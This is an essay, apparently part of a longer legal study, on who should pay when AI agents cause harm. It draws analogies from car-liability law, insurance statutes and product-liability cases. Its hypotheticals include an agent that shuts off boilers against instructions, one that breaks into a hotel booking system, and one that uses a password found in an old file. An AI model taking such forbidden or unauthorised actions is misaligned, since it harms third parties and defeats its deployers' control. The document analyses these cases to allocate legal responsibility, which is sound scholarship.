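Agents often pass tasks to other agents, much as children sometimes let a friend drive the family car. In *Thixton v. Palmer*, a Kentucky case that Stewart discusses, a son took his mother's car out with friends, then moved to the back seat and let one of them drive. While trying to free the front wheels from streetcar tracks, the friend swerved to the curb and injured a boy on a bicycle. The court treated the friend's negligence as the son's and held the mother liable.

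Courts had disagreed for decades about employees who turned their job over to someone else. Many held the employer liable if the employee stayed and took part. In an early English case, a cart driver had handed the reins to a stranger but remained in the cart, and his employer had to pay. Some courts excused the employer if the employee had left.

That distinction would work badly for AI agents. If the building firm's agent asked a second agent to set the boilers and checked the result, the firm would be liable for the second agent's mistakes. If the firm's agent handed over the whole job and checked nothing, the firm could argue that it wasn't liable because its agent had, in effect, left the cart. The firm would have a reason to prefer the more dangerous arrangement. Holding the firm liable in both cases would be better, since it could have stopped its agent from delegating.

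### Supervision, and the cost of proving it

The doctrine's main attraction is that it places liability on someone who can supervise. Dr. Smythe could decide whether his son Frank was fit to have the car, even though he could not drive for him. A deployer can make similar decisions about permissions, approvals and which agent to buy. The doctrine's effect on behavior is less certain. The Tennessee Supreme Court cited figures on how often teenagers crash, but none showing that parents supervise more closely where the doctrine applies.

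Making liability depend on control could discourage supervision. Paul Hill's father had a chance of escaping liability partly because he had left the rules to someone else. If giving up control were a defense, the building firm could protect itself by giving its agent complete freedom. A court should therefore ask whether the firm could have kept control when it set up the agent, not whether it still had control on the night of the flood.

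The defendant can also dispute each element. In the discussion of Florida's rule, the firm expected to pay $150 a winter if a court judged the agent by the standard of a careful caretaker. Suppose the clinic must also prove the firm's status as head of household, the agent's purpose and the firm's control, and has an 80% chance of proving each. If the three are independent, its chance of proving them all is about 51%, so the firm's expected payment falls to about $77. An agent with half the risk would then save the firm about $38 a winter instead of $75.

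Legal fees would add to the firm's costs and so restore some of its incentive, but they would also discourage people with small claims from suing. Florida's broader rule largely avoids these disputes because it requires only the owner's permission, although courts there still argue about which machines are dangerous.

### Households that run their own agents

Suppose a family in an upstairs apartment uses an agent to order groceries, pay bills and control the heating. Before a week's vacation in January, the sixteen-year-old daughter tells it to turn the heat off. The pipes freeze and flood the apartment below. The daughter was careless, so a court would not have to find that the software did anything wrong. Her parents supplied the agent for the family, and she used it with their permission for a family purpose.

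The parents could still object that an agent is not a car. In *King v. Smythe*, the court excluded golf sticks from the doctrine because people do not use them on public highways. Many household agents are closer to golf sticks. One that plans meals, for example, is unlikely to hurt a stranger. An agent that controls the heat above a neighbor's apartment, or can enter other people's computers, is closer to a car. If a legislature extended the doctrine to homes, limiting it to agents with such powers would make sense.

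Suppose instead that the family told the agent to save energy but keep the apartment above fifty degrees, and the agent turned off the heat anyway. Nobody in the family was careless. The argument for making the family pay is weaker than for the building firm, because the family could do less to prevent the flood. Dr. Smythe presumably knew roughly how well his son drove, but a family cannot try an agent in an empty building first, and is unlikely to read its logs or change many of the developer's settings.

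The developer might answer that the family had shaped the agent. An article published by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, describes agents that adapt to their users until each is unique and nobody can fully predict what it will do. It suggests that society may sometimes want to hold such agents themselves responsible. But an injured person could not collect a judgment from an agent without money, just as they could not collect one from a penniless son. The developer decided how the agent would learn and which safeguards users could change, so adaptation should not by itself shift liability to the family.

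Arbel and colleagues think it may eventually be wise to require everyone who deploys a capable agent to do so through an A-corp. This would identify the family behind the agent, but an underfunded A-corp would help neither the neighbor nor the clinic.

Even without an A-corp, many families are close to judgment-proof. If the agent were as risky as the building firm's, a strictly liable family with $40,000 in savings and insurance would expect to lose only $40 of the $200 in expected harm each winter. If the developer could halve the risk for $50 a household, the family would not pay for it, because it would save only $20. A developer that had to pay for the floods would halve the risk, because it would save $100 per household.

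Parents would still be liable if their own carelessness contributed, for instance if they ignored a frost warning or kept using an agent that had already turned off the heat once. But the neighbor's claim should not depend on whether the people upstairs count as a family. Three roommates who share an agent have no head of household, but their pipes can flood the same apartment.

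## Owner-consent statutes, compulsory insurance and the rental-car exemption

An owner-consent statute makes a vehicle's owner liable for the negligence of anyone driving it with permission, so a court does not have to decide whether the driver belongs to the owner's household. New York's legislature passed such a law in 1924, seven years after the state's highest court rejected the family purpose doctrine in *Van Blaricom*.

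### New York's statute, clause by clause

The law is now section 388 of the New York Vehicle and Traffic Law, *Negligence in Use or Operation of Vehicle Attributable to Owner* (2019). It makes every owner liable for death, injury or property damage resulting from negligent use or operation of the vehicle by anyone using it with the owner's express or implied permission, whether "in the business of such owner or otherwise".

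The phrase about business ended most of the old disputes over agency. Before 1924, someone who had merely lent a car was liable only if the driver was their employee or agent and was on their business, as the New York Appellate Division explained in *Shepard v Power* (2020). In *Plaumbo v. Ryan* (1925), Justice Tompkins directed a verdict for a car's owner, then decided this was a mistake and ordered a new trial. He thought the legislature wanted to stop owners from escaping liability, as many had, by claiming that the driver had no authority or was not on their business. An owner can still deny giving permission, but permission is usually easier to prove than whose business the driver was on.

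"Owner" means whoever holds title to the vehicle. A leasing company is an owner because it keeps the title until the lease ends, but a bank that lends money for a car and keeps only a security interest is not. If a vehicle has several owners, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them.

"Use or operation" covers more than driving. In *Arcara v. Moresse* (1932), a New York court reasoned that a borrower who is in the car and in charge is still operating it, "though the hands at the wheel are those of a substitute". When one vehicle tows another, the statute treats the driver as operating both, and both owners are liable.

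For the owner to be liable, the driver must have been negligent, but the victim need not be able to sue the driver. In *Tikhonova v Ford Motor Co* (2004), a Russian diplomat drove into the back of another vehicle, catastrophically injuring his passenger. He had diplomatic immunity, so the passenger sued two Ford companies that had leased the car to the Russian mission. Justice Saxe let the claim proceed because the statute refers to the driver's negligence, not the driver's liability. Justice Williams dissented, arguing in part that a blameless owner who pays damages should be able to recover the money from the driver.

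The statute was meant to give victims "a financially responsible insured person against whom to recover for injuries", so it also requires any liability policy issued to an owner to cover this liability. It does not protect the careless driver. In *Shepard v Power*, a man died after hitting a guardrail in a borrowed car, and the court refused to let his estate collect from the car's owner.

A legislature could adapt most of these clauses to AI agents. An agent's account settings would make permission easy to prove. The phrase "or otherwise" would cover the employee in the earlier example whose agent broke into a hotel's booking system to arrange a vacation. The rule on towing would suit agents that work together, because the victim could collect from any of the firms that deployed them.

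The negligence clause is the main obstacle. *Tikhonova* helps a little because it treats whether a driver was careless and whether he can be sued as separate questions, but the diplomat in that case was a person who owed others a duty of care. The legislature would have to add the caretaker standard. The building firm would then expect to pay $150 a winter, the same as under Florida's rule. The firm, like the Ford companies, could not recover the money from the driver, but it might recover some from the developer.

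### Michigan's presumption and California's caps

The *Michigan Vehicle Code*'s owner-liability rule applies when someone drives a car with the owner's consent or knowledge. It presumes both if the driver is an immediate relative, so the owner has to prove otherwise. A statute on agents could similarly presume that a deployer permitted anything its agent did with the deployer's passwords. If an agent found the boiler password in an old maintenance file and used it, the deployer would have to show that it had taken the password out of the agent's reach.

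California adopted its own statute in 1929. The Supreme Court of California later cited *Plaumbo v. Ryan* to describe the statute's purpose in *Souza v. Corti*. California's *Vehicle Code section 17151* caps the liability of an owner who merely gave permission at $15,000 for one person's death or injury, $30,000 for everyone hurt in the accident and $5,000 for property damage. The owner owes no punitive damages for the driver's conduct. The caps do not apply when the driver was the owner's employee or agent.

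The caps on the owner's liability are now lower than the insurance California requires. Since January 2025, most drivers have needed at least $30,000 of cover for one person's injuries, $60,000 for all injuries and $15,000 for property damage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Insurance's *AB 2361* (2026). Those minimums will rise again in 2035, but the caps have not changed since 1967.

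A similar cap would make liability for an AI agent almost meaningless. The clinic's $200,000 loss is property damage, so the building firm would owe only $5,000. The firm's expected payment would be $5 a winter, and using an agent with half the risk would save it $2.50.

### A car lent into another state

Borrowers sometimes drive a car from a state without such a statute into a state that has one. Young, who lived in New Jersey, lent his car to Michael Balbino for a day without restricting where he could take it. Balbino drove to New York and negligently hit a man named Masci. Young was not in New York, Balbino was not working for him, and New Jersey law would not have made Young pay. Masci sued Young in New Jersey under New York's statute and won.

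Young argued that this took his property without due process of law, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Young v. Masci* (1933). Justice Brandeis wrote that a state can impose responsibility for injuries within its borders, and that an agreement made elsewhere cannot remove that power. Young had accepted the legal consequences in New York by permitting Balbino to drive there. Brandeis added that many considered ordinary agency law inadequate for car accidents, and that states could go beyond it.

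Brandeis wrote in his opinion that a person who sets in motion the means of an injury in another state can be liable there, "whether the means employed be a responsible agent or an irresponsible instrument". An AI agent is arguably both, since it makes choices but cannot be held responsible for them. Under this reasoning, a state's constitutional power to make the deployer pay does not depend on which description fits better.

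Permission to enter the state is harder to apply to AI agents. Young knew, or could have guessed, that a car lent for a day in New Jersey might go to New York. A firm that gives an agent open internet access may have no idea which state or country the next server it contacts is in. Still, a firm that puts no limit on the agent's network access is in much the same position as Young, who put no limit on the trip, even if the firm objects that it never agreed to the laws of all those places. *Young v. Masci* also concerned American states, so it would not by itself let an Australian agency enforce an Australian liability rule against an American company.

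### From proof after an accident to compulsory insurance

Making owners liable does not help a victim if neither the driver nor the owner has money. States first tried to address this with financial-responsibility laws, which required drivers who had caused harm to prove they could pay for it, but did not require every driver to buy insurance.

New York's version took effect in 1942. Jones described it in *The New York Motor Vehicle Safety Responsibility Act* just after the governor signed it. After an accident, the state suspended the driver's license and the owner's registration unless they were insured or posted security for the damages. They also had to show that they could pay for future accidents. If someone failed to pay a court judgment from an accident, nobody could register the car in New York until that person paid or settled. This applied even to a lender that repossessed the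 car, so Jones expected lenders to require borrowers to buy insurance.

New Hampshire's 1937 law, the model for New York's, raised the share of insured cars from 36% to 75%. New York's insurance superintendent objected that even this left many drivers uninsured, and preferred compulsory insurance. Massachusetts had required insurance since 1927, but few states followed for decades. Twenty-two states required it by 1975 and forty-five by 1997.

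A financial-responsibility law would work badly for AI agents. It influences drivers by threatening their right to drive, which they need and cannot easily replace. A deployer that lost the right to use one agent could open another account the same day, perhaps through a new company. The first victim might also suffer a very large loss, because one agent can act in many places before anyone notices. Compulsory insurance would protect that victim if the required coverage reflected how much harm the agent could cause.

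### Whether insured drivers take less care

Supporters of New York's 1942 law argued that it would make drivers more conscious of safety than compulsory insurance would. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Cohen and Dehejia tested the related idea that people drive less carefully once an insurer will pay for the harm they cause. Their data were yearly figures for the fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998.

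Comparing deaths with the share of uninsured drivers could be misleading, because a rise in deaths might itself persuade people to buy insurance. Cohen and Dehejia therefore focused on people who bought insurance because a new law required it. They used the law's arrival as an instrumental variable, an outside change that affects insurance and should affect deaths only through insurance. They also controlled for lasting differences between states, national changes from year to year, and factors such as income, unemployment and the share of trucks on the road.

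Compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by about 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Traffic deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage point that share fell. In an average state with roughly 1,000 deaths a year, this meant about 26 more deaths.

That result is less secure than it looks. Cohen and Dehejia found no clear overall change in deaths when they measured the direct effect of compulsory insurance laws. They explain this by arguing that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully to avoid being caught, which offset the worse driving of those who had bought insurance. This is possible, but the 2% figure is essentially the laws' effect on deaths divided by their effect on insurance, so a clear figure is surprising when the effect on deaths is unclear. The calculations also cover different years, because the data on uninsured drivers began only in 1976.

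Cohen and Dehejia also studied no-fault laws, under which drivers claim for their own injuries from their own insurers and can sue each other only in more serious cases. Most states that adopted these laws introduced compulsory insurance at the same time, and earlier studies had not separated the two. Some of those studies found that no-fault laws increased traffic deaths, one found a decrease, and others found no significant effect. By comparing no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance, Cohen and Dehejia estimated that limiting lawsuits raised deaths by about 6%. Nationwide, that would be 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year. In the few years around each law's adoption, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance.

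If drivers do respond this way, the finding is worrying for AI. Even fully insured drivers have a strong reason to avoid crashes, because crashes hurt them too. The building firm's managers won't be hurt when the clinic floods, so money is a larger part of their reason to be careful. Insurance can remove that financial reason unless the premium depends on what the firm does.

Compulsory insurance can still increase care among firms with little to lose, such as one that runs its heating through an A-corp holding $20,000, provided the insurer charges less for a safer agent. If the premium is the same for both agents, the firm gains nothing by choosing the safer one, whereas it stood to save $10 when it was uninsured.

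### The exemption for rental companies

By the early 2000s, New York was the only state that put no limit on a leasing company's liability for its customers' driving. Koevary reports in *Automobile leasing and the vicarious liability of lessors* (2005) that the finance arms of General Motors, Ford and Honda, which provided 75% of New York's car leases, stopped leasing there because of section 388, the law that imposed this liability. Connecticut and Rhode Island had recently changed similar laws after lessors threatened to leave.

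A Rhode Island case had frightened the industry. According to WardsAuto, a driver in a car leased through JP Morgan rear-ended another vehicle and killed the parents of a baby, who survived. The baby's guardians collected $1.3 million from the driver's insurance, then sued the bank as the car's owner. The bank's insurer paid a $28 million jury award, and the bank stopped leasing cars.

The industry's total for New York claims needs care because it measures what victims sought rather than what they received. In a survey by the lessors' own association, reported in The Auto Channel's *Vicarious Liability Threatens New York Leasing* (2003), members counted 2,564 claims seeking about $6.7 billion between 2000 and mid-2003, or about $1.9 billion a year. Insurance Journal's *N.Y. Auto Industry Restarts Stalled Drive to Reform Vicarious Leasing Liability Law* (2005) puts the law's cost to leasing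 firms at more than $130 million a year, about 7% of the annual amount sought.

Congress ended the dispute with the Graves Amendment of 2005. A company in the business of renting or leasing vehicles is no longer liable under state law merely for owning one, unless the company itself was negligent or committed a crime. The amendment overrides statutes like New York's for rental firms, but it does not protect a person who lends a car to a friend.

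Five years later, a Senate subcommittee heard from both sides. James (2010), in *NHTSA Oversight*, spoke as president of the Truck Renting and Leasing Association for a coalition that included Hertz, Ford and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. He mainly argued that a rental firm cannot control how or where a customer drives, or even stop the customer from crossing into a state with unlimited liability. He described four British sailors who rented a car from Alamo in Florida in 1991. The driver fell asleep, the car ended up in a canal and three of them died. A jury ordered Alamo to pay $7.7 million, although nobody blamed it for the accident.

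James also submitted a letter from Sharon Faulkner, who had run a small rental company in Albany. A customer had agreed to be the only driver but lent the car to her son, who hit a pedestrian in New York City. The car came back undamaged, so Faulkner first learned of the accident when the victim sued more than a year later. She wrote that hers was one of over 300 rental companies that closed in New York while such laws were in force.

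That number is weak evidence, because New York's law was in force for eighty-one years and rental companies close for many reasons. The accounts of her own case are also inconsistent. James told the senators that the victim had collected substantial damages and driven her out of business, but Faulkner wrote only that the lawsuit was the "final straw" that made her sell the company.

Ira Leesfield, a Florida injury lawyer, gave the opposing case in *NHTSA Oversight*. He argued that states had made rental companies liable to give them a reason to promote safety. Florida has millions of visitors, some of whom are used to driving on the other side of the road. A visitor can injure a resident, return the car and fly home, and the victim may have nobody to collect from. Hospitals and public programs such as Medicaid pay much of the cost. Leesfield wanted Congress to repeal the amendment and leave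 the matter to the states.

Leesfield overstated his case by calling the exemption complete immunity, since a company remains liable for its own negligence. James relied on this point, noting that a victim could still sue over a badly maintained truck or a careless decision to rent to someone. But negligence law covers only what a court can see and judge. No court would call a rental company careless for failing to study which customers crash and charge them more, but a company that paid for every accident would have a reason to do so.

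No published study appears to have compared accidents before and after the amendment. A researcher could compare rental-car crashes before and after 2005 in states that had made rental firms liable and in states that never had. Without such a study, nobody can say how much care the old liability produced. Cohen and Dehejia's results concern drivers' own liability and insurance, so they are only indirect evidence about owners.

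The effect on victims is clearer, and it has worsened. James assured the senators that no rental vehicle was uninsured, because the amendment let states keep their insurance requirements. In April 2026, New York's highest court ruled in *Second Child v. Edge Auto* that the amendment overrides a state law requiring rental firms to provide primary liability insurance for their renters. Bloomberg Law's *NY High Court Limits Auto Rental Liability Insurance Requirement* (2026) reports a four-to-three vote. The state can still require rental firms to insure other liabilities, according to the passage quoted by New York Appellate Digest.

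The amounts at stake were small. Barclay Damon's *No Need for Rental Companies to Provide Primary Insurance to Statutory Minimum* gives the minimums as $25,000 for bodily injury and $10,000 for property damage. But the judges had difficulty separating required insurance from liability. Judge Garcia said at oral argument in the New York Court of Appeals' *Second Child v. Edge Auto, Inc* (2026) that the insurance rule "sounds a lot like vicarious liability to me". Under either rule, the rental company pays because a customer drove badly. If a legislature exempts AI developers from liability but wants them to carry insurance for their customers' victims, it should state plainly that the exemption leaves the insurance duty in place.

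### Who owns an agent rented by the hour

A firm that rents an agent over the internet usually owns only its account and instructions. The developer owns the model, and a cloud company may own the computers. If liability followed ownership, as it does for cars in New York, the developer would correspond to the rental company and the firm to the customer. The developer would have to pay when the firm was careless, for example when a building firm left its agent able to switch off the boilers.

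An exemption like the Graves Amendment would protect the developer from that liability, but it would do more harm here than in the car rental business. When a rented car hits someone, there is nearly always a driver who can be negligent and may have insurance. The agent can be neither sued nor insured in its own name. If the developer were exempt and the firm had made no careless decision, the clinic would bear the whole loss. The law should therefore not exempt the owner unless it makes someone else liable for the agent's own mistakes.

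James's argument about control is also weaker for a developer that runs the model on its own computers. Faulkner did not learn of her customer's accident until more than a year later. A developer that hosts an agent can record every instruction and action, block some kinds of task and close an account while the agent is still working. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching records of past runs. A developer can also update the model for all its customers at once, whereas Hertz can't quickly improve its customers' driving.

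The developer still may not know that the building next door is a clinic or that a sensor is broken, and some customers will insist that it keep no records of their work. The developer also did not choose to connect the agent to the boilers. The building firm should therefore remain liable to the clinic as if it owned the agent, while the developer pays for the share of the harm that better training or monitoring would have prevented. As with a deployer's control, that share should depend on what the developer could have monitored, even if it chose not to.

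California has recently dealt with a similar business, Turo, which runs a website where people rent their own cars to strangers. Under a 2010 law, such a platform took on all of the owner's liability, without the caps that protect the owner. Turo told the California Assembly Committee on Insurance that it had paid over $4 million to settle these claims since 2020, and that its exposure was unlimited even when it could not have prevented an accident. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that Turo profits from every rental, while many of the car owners have too little money to help a badly injured victim. The committee noted that nobody had collected data on how often these cars crash.

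The bill first proposed the ordinary owner's caps. The version signed in September 2026, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2361* (2026), instead requires platforms to assume liability of at least $250,000 for one person's injuries, $500,000 for all injuries and $100,000 for property damage. Under a $100,000 limit, the building firm would expect to pay $100 a winter for floods, and an agent with half the risk would save it $50. This saving is only half the value of the harm prevented, but it is twenty times what the firm would save under the owner's cap.

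Two other provisions of the California law would be useful for agents. A platform must keep electronic records of when and where someone else used the car. If people dispute who controlled the car at the time of an accident, the platform takes on the claim. The owner's insurer reimburses the platform if the owner turns out to have been in control. Under a similar rule, the clinic could collect from the building firm before anyone had worked out whether a setting or an update caused the flood.

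### Downloaded models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run them. The developer cannot watch, update or switch off a downloaded copy. The developer is like a company that has sold a car, and under section 388 a seller is not an owner once the buyer has taken delivery. The firm that runs the copy should therefore count as both owner and deployer. It also has more control than a firm that rents a model, because it can retrain the copy or refuse to use it.

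Cloud companies complicate this, because a firm may run a downloaded model on rented computers. A cloud company that supplies only the computers is closer to a bank that financed a car, and New York's statute excludes such lenders. A cloud company that chooses the model, maintains it and sells access to it as an agent is closer to the rental company.

Basing liability on formal ownership would also encourage developers to change their contracts to avoid it. Some lessors who left New York offered "balloon" loans instead. The customer drove the same kind of car for the same period and could return it at the end, but held the title in the meantime, so the finance company was not liable. These loans did not make anyone drive more safely, and Koevary notes that they cost customers more in interest and sales tax.

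A developer could do much the same by transferring ownership of each copy to the customer while continuing to run and update it. A statute should therefore base liability on who can change or stop the agent, whatever the contract calls them. Even that rule would give developers some reason to publish weights and give up control. But they would lose the income from hosting and might still be liable if the released model was defective.

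### Insurance for agents

In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. The building firm would have to check whether its policy contained such an exclusion. Since 2025, some insurers at Lloyd's of London have offered a policy, developed by the startup Armilla, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did when tested. That policy might not help the firm if its agent had always had a 1 in 1,000 chance of shutting off the wrong boiler, because the agent's performance would not have declined.

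In *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) argue that the law should require insurance for some uses of AI and impose strict liability for some of its harms. They expect insurers to encourage safety by linking premiums to standards and certification. Three of the seven contributors worked for a Japanese insurer or its research laboratory, and insurers would profit if the law required insurance. But the argument that some users have too little money to pay for the harm they cause is the same one that led states to require car insurance.

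Weil and colleagues distinguish alignment failures from capability failures, in which a system is not good enough for its task. They expect capability failures to become rarer as models improve. Alignment failures may become more costly, because a more capable agent can do more damage. An insurer that based next year's premium on last year's claims could therefore charge too little for alignment failures.

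Such claims may also arrive together, because many firms use the same few models, whereas one driver's mistake does not make thousands of other drivers repeat it. Suppose an insurer covers ten thousand building firms at $200 each and collects $2 million a winter. In a normal winter, it pays out the same amount for ten floods at $200,000 each. If a faulty update made the agents at five hundred firms shut off their boilers during one cold week, the floods would cost $100 million, or fifty winters' premiums. The insurer would need large reserves, insurance of its own or a limit on how many customers could use one model. A limit might also improve safety by giving firms a reason to choose different models.

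An insurer cannot reliably judge from past claims which agent is safer. If five thousand firms use a model with a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a flood each winter, and another five thousand use one with half that risk, the insurer should expect five floods in the first group and two or three in the second. Chance could easily reverse that ranking in any one winter, and the developers may replace both models before the insurer has enough data. Insurers would therefore have to rely on simulator tests and on settings they can inspect. An insurer could easily give a discount for a lock on the boiler switch. To give one for better training of the model, it would need the developer's cooperation, and it would have more power to demand this than a single building firm.

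## Carmakers: from no duty to strangers to liability for defects

Most of the rules so far make an owner, employer or parent pay, but in the flooded clinic example only the developer can retrain the agent. For much of the nineteenth century, a person injured by a badly made product usually could not sue its maker, because under a rule called privity the maker owed a duty of care only to the party it had a contract with, normally its direct buyer.

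### The mail coach

In August 1840, a mail coach broke down on its way to Holyhead, and its driver, Winterbottom, fell and was left lame for life. Wright had a contract with the Postmaster-General to supply the coach and keep it in repair. A different contractor supplied the horses and employed Winterbottom.

In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), the English Court of Exchequer held that the driver, Winterbottom, had no claim against Wright. Lord Abinger feared that allowing the claim would let any passenger or passerby hurt by an overturned coach sue, with "the most absurd and outrageous consequences". He accepted that Winterbottom might have no remedy against anyone. Baron Alderson thought that if the court allowed a claim by someone outside the contract, it would have no reason to refuse others.

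Judges later disagreed about how much *Winterbottom v. Wright* had decided. Wright had not built the coach, and Winterbottom had based his claim only on Wright's contract with somebody else. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, Lord Macmillan pointed out that Winterbottom had never alleged that Wright breached a duty owed to him. Lord Buckmaster, dissenting, thought *Winterbottom* showed that no manufacturer was liable to a third party for careless construction.

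On Buckmaster's reading, the clinic could not sue the developer, because the developer had a contract only with the building firm. If that contract also excluded liability for floods, the developer would have no legal reason to prevent them.

### A wheel made of bad wood

Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick at eight miles an hour when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled. The car collapsed and threw him out. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from the Imperial Wheel Company. Imperial had supplied Buick with 80,000 wheels, and none before this one had been found to have defective wood. Buick had not tested the wheel, although a reasonable inspection could have revealed the defect.

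In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), New York's highest court held Buick liable. Judge Benjamin Cardozo started with an earlier New York case in which a company had mislabeled a poison and sold it to a druggist. The druggist's customer recovered damages from the company, because anyone could foresee that the mistake would endanger whoever ended up with the poison.

Buick argued that this exception to privity covered only things meant to injure or destroy, such as poisons and explosives. Cardozo replied that New York's courts had since applied it to a painter's scaffold and a restaurant's coffee urn. A coffee urn isn't meant to injure anyone, but a badly made one can explode. The test was whether the product would be dangerous if its maker was careless.

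Cardozo then set out when a maker owes a duty to people it has no contract with. Careless construction must make danger probable, not merely possible, and the maker must know that people other than the buyer will use the product without further testing. Buick's car could go fifty miles an hour, so a weak wheel was almost certain to injure someone. Buick also knew that others would use the car, because it had three seats and the buyer was a dealer. Requiring privity would have protected only the dealer, the one person who almost certainly would not use the car.

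Buick also argued that it had bought the wheel from a reputable company. Cardozo answered that Buick was responsible for the finished car and should have run simple tests on its parts. He did not decide whether the maker of a part could also be liable to the car's user.

MacPherson still had to prove carelessness. In *The Myths of MacPherson*, Goldberg and Zipursky reject the common view that the decision imposed an early form of strict liability.

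A company that builds an agent on another company's model is in much the same position as Buick. By Cardozo's reasoning, it should test the finished agent even if the model has a good reputation. The condition about new tests might help it avoid liability, though. Cardozo distinguished an older case, in which a boiler exploded after the buyer tested it, because the maker knew that its own test was not the final one. An agent's developer could require customers to test the agent before connecting it to machinery. A court should give that requirement little weight if customers could not have found the problem. For example, if the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a flood each winter, a one-winter trial in one building will almost certainly not reveal the problem.

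### Strict liability, and the return to reasonableness

In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. California's highest court let the jury infer that the bottler had been careless, but Justice Roger Traynor wanted to hold it liable even without carelessness. He argued that the maker could best reduce the danger, and could insure against the remaining injuries and spread the cost among its customers.

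New Jersey's highest court reached a similar result through contract law in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960). The steering failed while Helen Henningsen was driving a new Plymouth that her husband had bought. The court held that the maker's implied promise of a safe car protected her too, and refused to enforce a standard clause that limited the maker's obligation to replacing defective parts.

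Traynor's view prevailed in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), in which a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit the user in the head. He wrote for the court that a maker is strictly liable when a defect in its product injures someone. Other states soon followed, and courts extended the rule to bystanders, a group that would include the clinic.

Strict liability works well for manufacturing defects. A court can compare MacPherson's wheel with a sound one and see that it was not what Buick meant to sell. With a design defect, every car matches the plans, so the court has to decide whether the plans should have been different, and nearly any product could be safer if it were slower, heavier or more expensive. Judges therefore gradually returned to weighing risk against cost, as they do in negligence cases, and the American Law Institute adopted that approach in its 1998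 restatement on products liability.

### Two tests for a bad design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. Some states use both. In California, the victim need only show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

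The clinic would prefer the consumer-expectations test, because anyone who tells an agent never to touch a boiler expects it to obey. The developer would object that the agent is too complex for ordinary expectations to settle the matter, and California's highest court has reserved the test for cases that everyday experience can decide. Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, think this limit will stop making sense for self-driving cars, because once software causes nearly all the injuries, it would keep nearly all victims from using the test.

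Under the risk-utility test, the clinic must say what the developer should have built instead. It could propose training with more practice cases in which a goal conflicts with a prohibition. To show that this would have worked, an expert might have to train another version of the model, which few victims could afford. The new training might also change how the agent does many other tasks. Abraham and Rabin expect it to become less and less clear what counts as an alternative design as cars keep learning from data, and note that trade secrets may hide the differences between designs.

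A lock on boiler shutdowns would be much easier to propose, because an engineer can describe, price and test it. Design-defect law therefore gives developers a stronger reason to add locks than to improve training, even though better training would also help where nobody thought to install a lock.

Either way, the clinic will need an expert. In January 2026, ClickClaims reported that a federal judge in New York had dismissed a driver's claim that a faulty Tesla touchscreen made her lose control of her car. She had offered no expert testimony, which the court required for claims about complex software.

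### An agent that rarely misbehaves

An agent that works properly in 999 winters out of 1,000 can still have a defective design if a different design would have prevented more harm than it cost. The agent's expected harm is $200 a winter. If a design change would have halved that for $50 per customer, leaving it out was unreasonable, because it would have prevented $100 of harm. If the change cost $150, the same agent with the same record would not be defective.

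The clinic must also show that the safer design would probably have prevented its own flood. This is difficult when the alternative only reduces the risk. If better training would have halved the risk, half of the floods would have happened anyway, so the clinic cannot show that the training would more likely than not have prevented its flood. If courts relied on these figures alone, a developer would pay for none of the floods if the training it left out would have cut the risk by 40%, but for all of them if the cut would have been 60%.

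An expert could solve much of this problem by testing both versions in a simulator. If the original shut off the boiler in 400 of 1,000 runs and the safer one in only three, the clinic would have a strong case.

The law professor Mark Geistfeld has suggested a simpler standard for self-driving cars, under which a maker would escape liability for design if tests before sale showed that its car was at least twice as safe as a conventional one and it had warned buyers of the remaining risks. Abraham and Rabin think this demands too little. They write that a chainsaw's guard can be badly designed even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard. For agents, such a rule would encourage developers to stop once their agent was twice as safe as a human caretaker, even if spending another $10 per customer would prevent $50 of harm.

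### Whether software is a product

American product liability developed around physical objects, and some courts have refused to apply it to ideas and information. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let the product claims continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling remains one trial judge's preliminary view.

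The distinction helps the clinic because a command to a boiler expresses no idea. It helps less if the agent sends a false report to the clinic's bank, because the harm then comes from the report's content.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 expressly covers software, including AI systems that run on the developer's own computers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the victim does not have to propose another design.

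The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. They must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. A developer remains liable for defects that come from its updates, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety, and cannot exclude this liability by contract. It can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member country has removed that defense.

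Yet the directive would probably not help the clinic. Only people, not companies, can claim under it, and it excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes. A patient hurt in the flood could claim, and so could a family whose home was flooded. The directive therefore gives a developer selling heating agents in Europe more reason to protect apartments than offices, although the same training would protect both.

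### The driver who dropped his phone

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot helps steer and control speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee bent down to look for his phone, went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

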